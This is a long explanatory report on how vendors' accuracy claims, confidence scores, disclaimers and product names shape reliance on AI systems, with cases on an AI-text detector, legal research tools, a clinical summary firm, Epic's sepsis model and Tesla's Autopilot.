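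People who used the 20% adviser without knowing how good it was were significantly less accurate than they had been alone. Those who knew avoided this loss. People with the 60% adviser did better than they had alone, and relied on it to a similar degree whether or not they knew how good it was. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the harm to participants expecting the poor advisers to be better than they were.

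The participants were already optimistic about these advisers, which nobody had advertised to them, perhaps because they had heard about AI in general for years. This supports giving buyers true figures, but it also suggests that removing false ones may not be enough to prevent unsafe use. If the maker of the mole app deletes "95%" and puts nothing in its place, customers may assume a figure just as high.

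### Exaggerated confidence beside each answer

The confidence level that many systems display with each answer is also a claim. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify which of three cities a photograph showed. The AI adviser was right 70% of the time for every group, but its displayed confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

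People followed 28% of the wrong advice when they saw honest confidence scores and 41% when the scores were inflated by only ten points. The AI's help raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points with honest scores, 7.2 with inflated scores, and 6.5 with scores that were too low, which led people to reject good advice. Only 26% of the people who saw inflated scores noticed that they were too high. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the AI, so a survey of trust would not have detected the effect.

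The claim was also visible when people made their decisions. Yin and colleagues similarly repeated their accuracy figure beside every prediction. A nurse may have seen the mole app's advertisement once, or never, so these experiments are better evidence about claims on a product's screen than about claims in a brochure.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues warned participants if the AI's confidence scores were inaccurate and gave them feedback on every practice case. 74% recognised the overconfidence, and participants followed the AI's wrong advice less often. They also rejected more of its correct advice, and their final results did not improve significantly. Correcting an inflated claim can therefore make people distrust a system that is still useful.

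### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Most of these experiments count following wrong advice as a mistake. Guo, Wu and colleagues object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) that this can count a decision as a mistake even when it was sensible given what the person knew. Suppose a junior doctor judges 70% of moles correctly and an app judges 90% correctly, and she cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. She does best by following it every time. The usual measure would record overreliance whenever she followed a wrong answer, although she would do worse if she rejected some answers at random.

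Guo and colleagues instead distinguish the loss caused by following a system too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it on the wrong occasions. An inflated accuracy figure mainly causes people to follow the system too often. If the app is right 60% of the time, the doctor should usually trust her own judgment, but she won't if she believes the advertised 90%. The true figure would correct this, but it wouldn't help her spot the photographs the app gets wrong. For that, she would need to know the app's weaknesses or have a way to check its answers.

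Inflated confidence was still harmful by this stricter test in the city photographs experiment, because it made people's final answers less accurate. However, participants in tasks like these have nobody to ask, whereas the nurse can send a patient to a dermatologist. Such experiments show that claims can make people defer to a machine, but they do not directly show that people skip a check they could have made.

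### Visible reasoning

Some chatbots list reasoning steps with an answer, which can make the answer look carefully thought out. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave five groups of 25 high school graduates eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an answer from an AI model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly, but few knew enough to solve the problems themselves.

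| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning steps | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of those steps | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the full reasoning steps made people accept more right answers and no more wrong ones. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that reasoning steps persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The results for the one-sided argument fit that conclusion better, but even there the rise in wrong answers accepted was only about four percentage points. The more worrying result is that when participants rated the steps as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of the answers they accepted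 were wrong.

A larger experiment, with 308 people, gives clearer evidence that explanations can mislead. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers that came with sources or with an explanation that visibly contradicted itself.

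These experiments tested the effect of what a chatbot displays, but not of what its maker calls it. Advertising a model as a "reasoning" model may raise expectations, as the claims about the imaginary AI mouse did. But reading a model's steps differs from reading that label, so the results may not apply to advertising.

### Can a disclaimer undo a claim?

Companies often pair a bold headline with a warning that the system makes mistakes. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested such a warning in an experiment with 400 online workers. Participants answered questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They then received advice from the chatbot GPT-4o, some of it deliberately bad, and could revise their answers. For one group, the advice always ended with a line telling them to verify the information. Another group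 saw the chatbot's uncertain words highlighted, and another had to work out its answer from hints.

Bo and colleagues measured whether people could tell good advice from bad by dividing the rate at which they followed helpful advice by the rate at which they followed unhelpful advice. A ratio of 1 means that people follow both equally. Of the three interventions, only the line about verifying significantly raised the ratio on the law school questions. It did not significantly raise the ratio on the jar task or improve final performance on either task. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a fixed message after seeing it many times, an effect that a session of about ten minutes is too short to show.

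In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one experiment, a notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. Specific warnings look more promising. In another study in the review, people caught more errors in three different tasks after reading descriptions of where the AI tended to fail. For the mole app, "less reliable on dark skin" should therefore help more than "results may be inaccurate", because it helps the nurse decide which patients to check.

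None of the behavioural experiments above paired a disclaimer with an inflated advertisement, so they do not show how much of an advertisement's effect a disclaimer would remove. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) combined persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend" with disclaimers and found no clear effect of either, but it was a school student's survey of 52 people and recorded only their opinions. The better evidence on warnings gives some support to the FTC's view that small print may not correct a false headline, but not to the idea that disclaimers are always useless.

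### From an online task to a hospital

Doctors can also trust an AI too much. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed 30 simulated patients with AI advice and rated their trust in the AI after each one. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The experimenters did not assign trust at random, so something else, such as how unsure a doctor felt, may explain part of these differences. Still, medical training did not remove the connection between trust and reliance.

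These doctors learned the right answer after every case. In a real clinic, a missed melanoma may be discovered a year later at another hospital, or never, and the nurse using the app gets no summary of how often it was right. Experience may therefore weaken a claim's influence less in medicine, and in other work where mistakes stay hidden, than it did in the study. A clinic could get feedback by having a dermatologist recheck a sample of the cases the app cleared, but it is less likely to do so if it already believes the advertisement.

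Other differences could make the experiments exaggerate the effect of claims. An online worker with a few cents at stake has little information except the figure, while a nurse has colleagues, training and a strong reason not to harm anyone. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that controlled experiments test cues one at a time, whereas people in real conversations with chatbots encounter many at once. Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of how customers or patients respond to errors by an organisation's own chatbot.

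People also rely on systems for reasons unrelated to how accurate they think the systems are. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone may follow a system to save time or reduce work, and that trust and reliance do not rise and fall together. A nurse with forty patients waiting may accept the app's result even if she thinks it is only 80% accurate. We would expect this if short-staffed institutions, rather than false claims, cause most unsafe use.

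There is good evidence for two steps in the chain from a false claim to an injury. Claims can change what people expect from a system, and figures on a screen can change how often people follow it, including when it is wrong. The worst outcome in these experiments was a wrong answer, in tasks where nobody could get hurt. The experiments also begin after someone has chosen the system, so they don't cover the decision to buy it.

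A few experiments have studied how people choose between systems, though not how institutions buy them. In the lemons experiment, people were less likely to choose bad systems when they saw truthful accuracy scores. Yin and colleagues describe a study by Kennedy and others in which people chose between pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would commit another crime. They generally paid most attention to the amount of training data, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy, and less often considered whether the training data were relevant. If hospital buyers think the same way, the claim "trained on two million images" could help sell the mole app to a clinic whose patients look nothing like the people in those images.

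Labels can strongly affect which system people choose. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered 365 people a large language model or a smaller, more efficient one. Showing them how much energy the models used raised the odds of choosing the smaller one more than 12-fold. Those who chose it were then less satisfied and rated its quality lower. But the participants were not committing to a contract, as a hospital does when it buys a system. A hospital may spend months comparing prices, calling other customers and running a pilot, and the people who sign are often not the ones who will use the product.

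Managers also decide whether to keep the dermatologist, and that decision may matter more to patients than how closely a nurse reads the screen. Researchers could test whether the claimed figure affects this decision by giving purchasing staff from different hospitals the same file on the mole app, with 95% in some copies and 80% in the others. They would then ask the staff whether they would buy the app and how many results they would still pay a specialist to check.

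## What does a vendor's accuracy figure tell a buyer?

Hospital buyers who read that a mole-checking app is 95% accurate learn only that it was right in 95% of the cases used to test it. They can't tell from the figure which cases the maker chose, what it counted as a right answer, or whether the errors were mostly missed melanomas or mostly false alarms. A maker can change the figure substantially by changing any of these, without inventing data. Even with a figure from a fair test, a clinic can't tell how many of its own alarms will be false, because that depends on how many of its patients have melanoma.

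### A thesis project sold as a general detector

Workado, an Arizona company once called Content at Scale, offered a program that marks sentences probably written by AI. On its website, the company claimed 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and other systems, and listed blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries among the training material. The FTC alleged in its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, that Workado had neither built nor trained the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and put it online for anyone to use.

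The 98.3% came from a real test, in which the students ran their model on academic text they had kept out of its training. Their project page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, gives 98.2% for this type of detector on research abstracts. But the students also published results for non-academic text, which is what most of Workado's customers submitted. On that text, according to the FTC, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written text. Workado chose to advertise the academic figure even though results for its customers' kind of writing were available.

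A test can also differ from real work in ways that are harder to notice. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested six general language models on a standard set of legal questions. In each question, the model reads a passage that cites a court case and picks which of five short summaries describes what that case decided. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, got 88.2% right. Demir then replaced the correct summary in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions with a similar one from another case, and let the models answer "none of these". On those questions, Gemini picked a wrong summary 37.8% of the time, and the older GPT-4o-mini did so 85.6% of the time. A lawyer looking for a case to support an argument often finds that no such case exists. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 88%, but that figure comes from a test in which the right answer was always on the list.

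### Out of 1,000 essays

Suppose a vendor truthfully says that its detector classifies 98% of AI-written essays and 98% of student-written essays correctly. A college runs it on 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, so the base rate (the share of screened cases that the detector is meant to catch) is 10%. The detector flags 98 of the AI essays and 18 of the 900 that students wrote themselves, so about one in six of the 116 accused students did nothing wrong. If AI had written only 20 of the 1,000 essays, half of the flags would be wrong.

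In general, the share of flags that are right is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f),

where b is the base rate, s is the share of AI texts that the detector catches, and f is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. When b is small, even a low f produces many false alarms. Weapon scanners face the same arithmetic, since almost everyone who walks through one is unarmed.

A buyer can't work out s or f from a single accuracy figure. A program that labelled every essay human would be 90% accurate on the college's batch but would catch no AI-written essays. The students' academic detector caught 99.7% of the AI-written abstracts in its test, and 96.8% of the abstracts it flagged were by AI. Because the test had equal numbers of both kinds, it must have wrongly flagged about 3.3% of the human ones, so nearly all of its mistakes were false accusations. On the college's 1,000 essays, it would produce about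 100 correct flags and 30 wrong ones. That is worse than the result above for 98% accuracy on both kinds of essay, although the detector's overall accuracy in its own test was almost the same.

The FTC's summary of the case has a similar problem. Its April 2025 press release contrasted the advertised 98% with an accuracy of "just 53 percent" on general-purpose text, and an official compared the product to a coin toss. But in the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the model caught, which doesn't measure how often it flagged human writing. If the model were also right about only 53% of human essays, the college would get 476 flags, 53 of them correct. If the overall figure of 74.5% comes from the same test, and half of the texts were human, the model classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, and the college would get about 91 flags, 53 of them correct. About 38 false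 accusations would still be far too many for a disciplinary process, but the detector's main fault would be missing nearly half of the AI essays.

Which error matters more depends on the user. Workado aimed its product mainly at marketers and other writers who wanted to know whether their text would pass as human. For someone checking AI-written copy before publishing it, a missed detection matters more, because another company's detector may catch the text later. A student has more to fear from being falsely accused of using AI. Workado presented that error as a strength on its website, claiming that the detector was so good that it would flag human writing if it sounded robotic.

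The FTC made its order against Workado final in August 2025, after a settlement, so no court tested the allegations. The order requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence for future claims and to publish a description of that evidence within a day of making a claim, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). With that description, a customer could see that a 98% accuracy figure was based on research abstracts.

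### Better detectors in schools

Other companies' detectors are much better than Workado's, and some vendors claim that their detectors wrongly flag less than 1% of human writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial products, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. The researchers also had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each abstract, and ran the texts through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI writing.

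| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2013–2015 abstracts that AI had polished | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| 2023–2025 abstracts that AI had polished | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| AI rewrites after the humanizer | 4% or less | 4% or less |

The first row, which covers 306 abstracts from before modern chatbots existed, supports the vendors. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of such texts, the chance of it flagging none of the 306 would be less than 5%.

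The second row is harder to interpret because some of the recent authors probably used AI, and nobody knows which ones. Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology abstracts and 2% of the chemistry ones. Theologians may use AI more than chemists, or the detector may be more likely to flag their prose even when they wrote it themselves. Karr and colleagues found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to get higher scores, but this analysis mixed originals with AI rewrites, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

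Whether the flags in the third and fourth rows are errors depends on the college's rules. They are false alarms if the college allows students to polish their own work with AI, and correct if it forbids AI editing. A vendor that measures false alarms only on untouched human writing can report a rate of less than 1% without counting these students. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which is fairly heavy polishing, so a student who only corrects her grammar may be less likely to be flagged than the table suggests.

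They conclude that honest editing now carries more risk of punishment than cheating with a humanizer. Their results support this only for the risk of being flagged. They tested abstracts, not student essays, and did not study what colleges do after a flag. A college that looks at a student's drafts before accusing her will punish fewer innocent people than one that relies on the score. Even so, a detector can have the false alarm rate its vendor advertises and still be a poor basis for discipline.

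### What "hallucination-free" meant to lawyers

Companies that sell legal research tools have long argued about what counts as an error. After courts began punishing lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, said that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". The vendors based such claims on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a database for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them.

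In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these tools with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly in advance, so they could not pick ones that would make the vendors look bad, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. They counted refusals and answers without sources as incomplete.

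| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Practical Law have the same hallucination rate, but Practical Law's is that low only because it failed to give a full answer to most of the questions. Excluding incomplete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers and nearly half of Practical Law's were hallucinated. A vendor can lower its product's error rate just by making it refuse more often. That may be sensible, but a buyer can only see it if the vendor reports the share of incomplete answers as well as the error rate.

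LexisNexis treated the results as a victory over its rival. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company explained that its promise was "not perfection", only that all linked citations were free of hallucinations. If a hallucination is a case that does not exist, the promise could be true while one answer in six was wrong. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it described and linked to a real case by another judge. Under that narrow definition, the citation was free of hallucinations because the case exists.

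In LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi noted that the study defined hallucination more broadly than some people do. He also complained that its first version had compared Lexis+ AI with Practical Law, a more limited product than Westlaw's research tool. The study did this partly because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company gave access after the first results came out, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

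Thomson Reuters responded that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it" (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024). Counting every incomplete answer as correct would have raised Westlaw's score only from 42% to 67%, so the rest of the gap with the company's 90% must come from different questions or more lenient grading. Magesh and colleagues included some deliberately awkward questions, such as ones with a false premise, but the tools also hallucinated on ordinary research questions. Without seeing Thomson Reuters' questions and grading rules, a law firm could not tell which figure better reflected the tool's accuracy on the firm's own work.

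The broad definition is more useful to a lawyer deciding how carefully to check an answer. A lawyer can find out in seconds that a case does not exist, but has to read a real case to find out that it says something else. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, a position paper from September 2026, similarly argues that a real citation does not make a legal claim reliable. In the interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender complained that the Westlaw and LexisNexis assistants often cited cases that did not support the stated principle.

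In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), this kind of error appeared in an appeal that a court-appointed lawyer had drafted with CoCounsel. The three citations that troubled the judges were to real legal authorities, but the quotations were made up. The brief also said that the court had overturned a sentence increase in an earlier case, when it had upheld the increase. The judges used the word "hallucinations" only for fictitious cases, but decided that citing real ones did not excuse the errors. They removed the lawyer, refused to pay him for the appeal and ordered new briefs, which delayed his client's case.

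The lawyer admitted that he hadn't known the program well and hadn't checked its work properly. He did not blame its advertising, so the case is evidence that he relied too much on a tool from a trusted company, but it doesn't establish whether a marketing claim encouraged him to. Such errors are common. Demir cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, 933 of which involved a real authority that did not support the point. The list covers general chatbots as well as legal products, so it cannot give an error rate for any of them.

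The rate also depends on the unit one counts. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that researchers had put together, not commercial products. One of them used GPT-5 to answer questions about European data protection law. Its sources failed to support 1.5% of its individual statements. But an average answer contained about 18 statements, and if each has a 1.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

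1 − (1 − 0.015)¹⁸ ≈ 24%.

The measured share of answers with at least one bad statement was 20.1%, slightly lower because some bad answers contained more than one. The rates fall to 0.9% of statements and 10.7% of answers if only statements that the sources flatly contradicted count as bad. A vendor could honestly advertise any of these four figures, and the highest is more than 20 times the lowest.

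Newer tests suggest that legal AI tools can do well compared with lawyers. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports a comparison on 210 research questions. Three specialist tools and ChatGPT scored between 79% and 81% for accuracy, while lawyers working without AI, the usual alternative, averaged 71%. The tools' error rate of about 20% was therefore lower than the lawyers' 29%, though it may sound alarming on its own. But lawyers still did better on about a third of the question types. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, whose products most American lawyers know best, did not take part, and vLex, another large vendor, withdrew before publication.

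Test results also become outdated. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after Magesh and colleagues tested the old one, and language models have improved a lot since then. The study's figures are good evidence that vendors overclaimed in 2024, but a poor guide to how often the same companies' tools make mistakes now.

### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, the chart-summary company that Texas investigated, advertised a "critical" hallucination rate and a "severe" hallucination rate, both below 1 in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General called these figures "likely inaccurate". At least four major Texas hospitals used the company's software.

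Pieces denied wrongdoing and insisted its figures were right. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company also denied there was any evidence of risk to the public and pointed out that the industry had no common system for classifying such errors. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, Pieces agreed in the September 2024 settlement to explain its metrics or hire an auditor, and to tell customers what kinds of data and models its products use and what risks they pose to patients. No court decided whether the rate was true. The attorney general's office did not reply when a reporter asked how the state had investigated it.

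One can still work out how much evidence such a claim needs. Suppose doctors check n summaries at random and find no severe errors. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.99999ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, n has to be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99999 ≈ 299,600.

So Pieces would need about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors, or about 474,000 in total if the doctors found one. At five minutes per summary, one doctor working full time would take about 12 years to check 300,000.

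Pieces had plenty of summaries to check. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had produced more than 5.4 million, which at the advertised rate would contain up to 54 severe errors. Pieces could also check many of them without a doctor reading each one. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company picked summaries at random, had a second AI look for possible severe hallucinations, and sent the suspicious ones to a doctor.

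This is a reasonable method, but its result depends on how many severe errors the second AI catches. If it misses half of them, the true rate is twice the measured one, and the doctor can't tell, because he sees only what it flags. Pieces could measure this by planting severe errors in a few hundred summaries and counting how many the second AI finds. Without that figure, screening more summaries would not establish the true rate.

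A hospital would also need to know what "severe" means. A wrong dose of a blood thinner is presumably severe, but a summary that leaves out an old allergy might not count as a hallucination, since nothing in it is invented. The advertised rate also excludes errors that Pieces classed as less serious, and doctors may care about those too.

### The sepsis alarm that Michigan tested

Before the recent wave of chatbots, several of these problems arose together in an older kind of AI, a model from Epic Systems that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic is the leading American supplier of hospital records software, and hundreds of hospitals used the model. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83 on a common measure of prediction, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Random guessing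 would score 0.5.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, which is a test on data and in settings that the maker did not choose. The model scored 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at their own institution. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, it raised an alarm for 22 of the roughly 66 sepsis cases in every 1,000 stays, and for 159 stays without sepsis. It therefore missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and gave about seven false alarms for each correct one. Epic objected that the study did not account for the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before they use the model.

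The timing of the alarms was also a problem. The model used antibiotic orders as one of its signals, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. An alarm triggered by such an order improves the score without helping the patient. In a 2024 study by another Michigan team, the model scored 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The score fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to around chance when they also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act on their suspicions.

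Epic revised the model in 2022. The news site STAT reported that the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. In a randomised trial of the old version in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, patients got antibiotics sooner when the model's warnings went to doctors and pharmacists. Even a weak predictor can help if the right people see its warnings early enough to respond.

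### What a careful buyer could have found

Workado's customers could have found the problem in an afternoon, because the detector was free for limited use. A marketer could have pasted in 20 pieces of AI-written copy and counted the misses. A detector that caught 98% of such text would miss five or more of the 20 less than once in 10,000 such tests, while one that caught 53% would usually miss about nine. Buyers could not easily have discovered why the detector failed, because Workado did not advertise that its model came from a thesis about academic writing.

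A college can check a claim of less than 1% false alarms almost as easily. It needs about 300 essays from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, with permission to upload them and the students' names removed. If the detector flags none, the claim is probably true for essays like those. The college should then have students polish some of their own work with AI in ways that its rules allow, and count how many of the polished pieces the detector flags. To estimate the number of false accusations from the two error rates, it also needs a rough guess at how many students cheat. It can try several guesses, and if the flags look unreliable under most of them, it doesn't need a more exact figure.

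A hospital could not have confirmed the error rate that Pieces advertised, but it could have refuted a badly exaggerated claim by checking a small sample of summaries. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding even one severe error in 500 summaries would be about 0.5%, so finding one would be a good reason to doubt the claim. Finding none would show only that the rate was probably below 0.6%. The hospital could also have asked how many summaries Pieces had checked, what counted as severe and how often the second AI missed an error, though Pieces was free to refuse to answer before the settlement.

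Law firms can check a tool's answers well, since reading cases is their job, and Thomson Reuters encouraged them to. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, wrote that many customers had compared the products and chosen Westlaw. But a firm that tries 20 questions will probably notice only large differences between tools, and grading 200 answers by hand, as Magesh and colleagues did, takes weeks of skilled work. A large firm can pay for that work. A lawyer working alone on a court-appointed case generally can't, so he has to rely on the vendor's figure or check every citation himself, which he should do anyway.

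The Epic model was the hardest for outsiders to judge, but it was among the easiest for a hospital to test. A hospital could run it silently for a few months and compare its alarms with existing records of which patients developed sepsis. It would need analysts who could define sepsis independently of the model and spot alarms that came too late. Michigan had such analysts, but many smaller hospitals had only Epic's figure. Hospitals had already been using the model for years when Michigan published its results.

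## Driver-assistance names and crashes: Tesla's Autopilot

Drivers usually learn the limits of a car's software on the road, so what they believe beforehand may matter more than it does for hospitals, which can test a sepsis alarm before relying on it. Critics have argued for years that Autopilot's name and Tesla's advertising lead drivers to stop paying attention. A state agency, a federal jury and several judges have examined Tesla's claims, but they faced different legal questions, and only the jury had to decide who was responsible for a crash.

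Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed and its distance from the car ahead. SAE International, an engineering association, grades automation from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself under all conditions. Autopilot is a Level 2 system. In *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, explains that the driver of a Level 2 car must keep watching the road and be ready to brake or steer. The car may fail to detect a vehicle beyond a hill or stop steering where the lane lines disappear. A Level 3 car monitors the road and alerts the driver to take over when necessary. A driver who treats Autopilot like a Level 3 system and looks away may miss hazards that the car also misses. Tesla's more expensive Full Self-Driving package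 added steering on city streets and recognition of traffic lights, but drivers still had to supervise it.

### What drivers thought the names allowed

*What's in a name?* (2020) reports a 2018 phone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 American drivers. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five Level 2 systems, giving the system's name but not the carmaker's. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought they could safely nap, compared with 3% for the others.

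About 800 people answered for each name, so the 15-point gap is much too large to be chance. But Autopilot was already famous, and some people had probably heard about it from Tesla's publicity or from videos of drivers letting go of the wheel, so the survey measured the name's reputation as well as the word itself. IIHS's *MD CAV Driving automation research program* (2022), a set of slides of further results, shows that 21% of drivers would have let go of the wheel with a system called Traffic Jam Assist. A modest name might have prevented many of the misunderstandings about Autopilot, but not all.

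Other carmakers' terms can mislead too. In *Drivers’ Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, online participants rated how they thought the driver and car shared the work under each of 13 common terms. For several terms, the ratings did not match the technical definition.

Drivers may keep a false impression of a system even after using it. For the AAA Foundation's *Impact of information on consumer understanding of a partially automated driving system*, researchers trained 90 people who had never driven a Level 2 car to use a real system under a made-up name, then had them drive it. Many of the differences in understanding and confidence that participants had before the drive remained afterwards, and some had grown. A likely reason is that an uneventful drive teaches people little about when the system fails. In Yin and colleagues' laboratory experiments,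 by contrast, a claim about accuracy lost most of its influence after people had watched the model perform.

These studies measured only beliefs. Researchers could measure the name's effect on attention by lending people identical cars for a month, telling half the drivers that the system is called Autopilot and the other half that it is called Driver Assist, and filming their eyes.

A driver who understands the name can also miss what the system is doing because the display is confusing, a problem better advertising would not fix. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos of the dashboard display in a Mercedes with similar features. Most of those without training struggled to notice when lane centering was inactive, and even those with training often couldn't explain why it was inactive.

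IIHS connected its survey to three fatal Tesla crashes between 2016 and 2019 in which Autopilot was on and the car did not detect the driver's hands on the wheel. IIHS president David Harkey said that Tesla's manual clearly called the steering function a "hands-on feature", but that the message hadn't reached everybody. The crashes show that some drivers ignored or didn't know about the instruction, but not whether they would have held the wheel if the system had a different name.

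### California's case against the names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, and it can suspend a licence over misleading advertising. It began investigating Tesla in May 2021. At the time, Tesla's website advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described a system designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The site also warned that the current features needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous.

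Sources give different dates for the start of the formal case. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) dates the accusations to November 2023. But the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV accuses Tesla of falsely advertising Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features* (2022) quotes two complaints filed on 28 July 2022. In them, the DMV argued that Tesla's disclaimer contradicted the misleading names and did "not cure the violation". The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023) mentions a further filing on 20 November 2023, which is probably the one the DMV meant in 2025.

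Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them by not objecting. It also argued that the First Amendment protected its advertising as truthful speech. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024), Tesla's lawyers later added that its website repeatedly told drivers to supervise the car. They said "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates, not that they already could. Tesla has also long compared Autopilot to an aeroplane's autopilot, which still needs a pilot.

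An administrative law judge heard the evidence on 21–25 July 2025 and proposed a decision in November, and the DMV adopted her findings on 16 December. Electrek, a news site that is often scathing about Tesla, describes her reasoning in *FSD false advertising case*. She found "Autopilot" ambiguous rather than plainly false, but found that a reasonable person could take it to mean that the car didn't need their constant, undivided attention. She called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take that name literally and that the line about "no action required" described its plans, but the judge pointed out that the line was in the present tense.

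She also considered surveys of how people understood the marketing. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that a polling expert hired by Tesla found that about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names. The case was under California law, but a third of buyers would easily meet the "significant minority" threshold in the FTC's test for deception.

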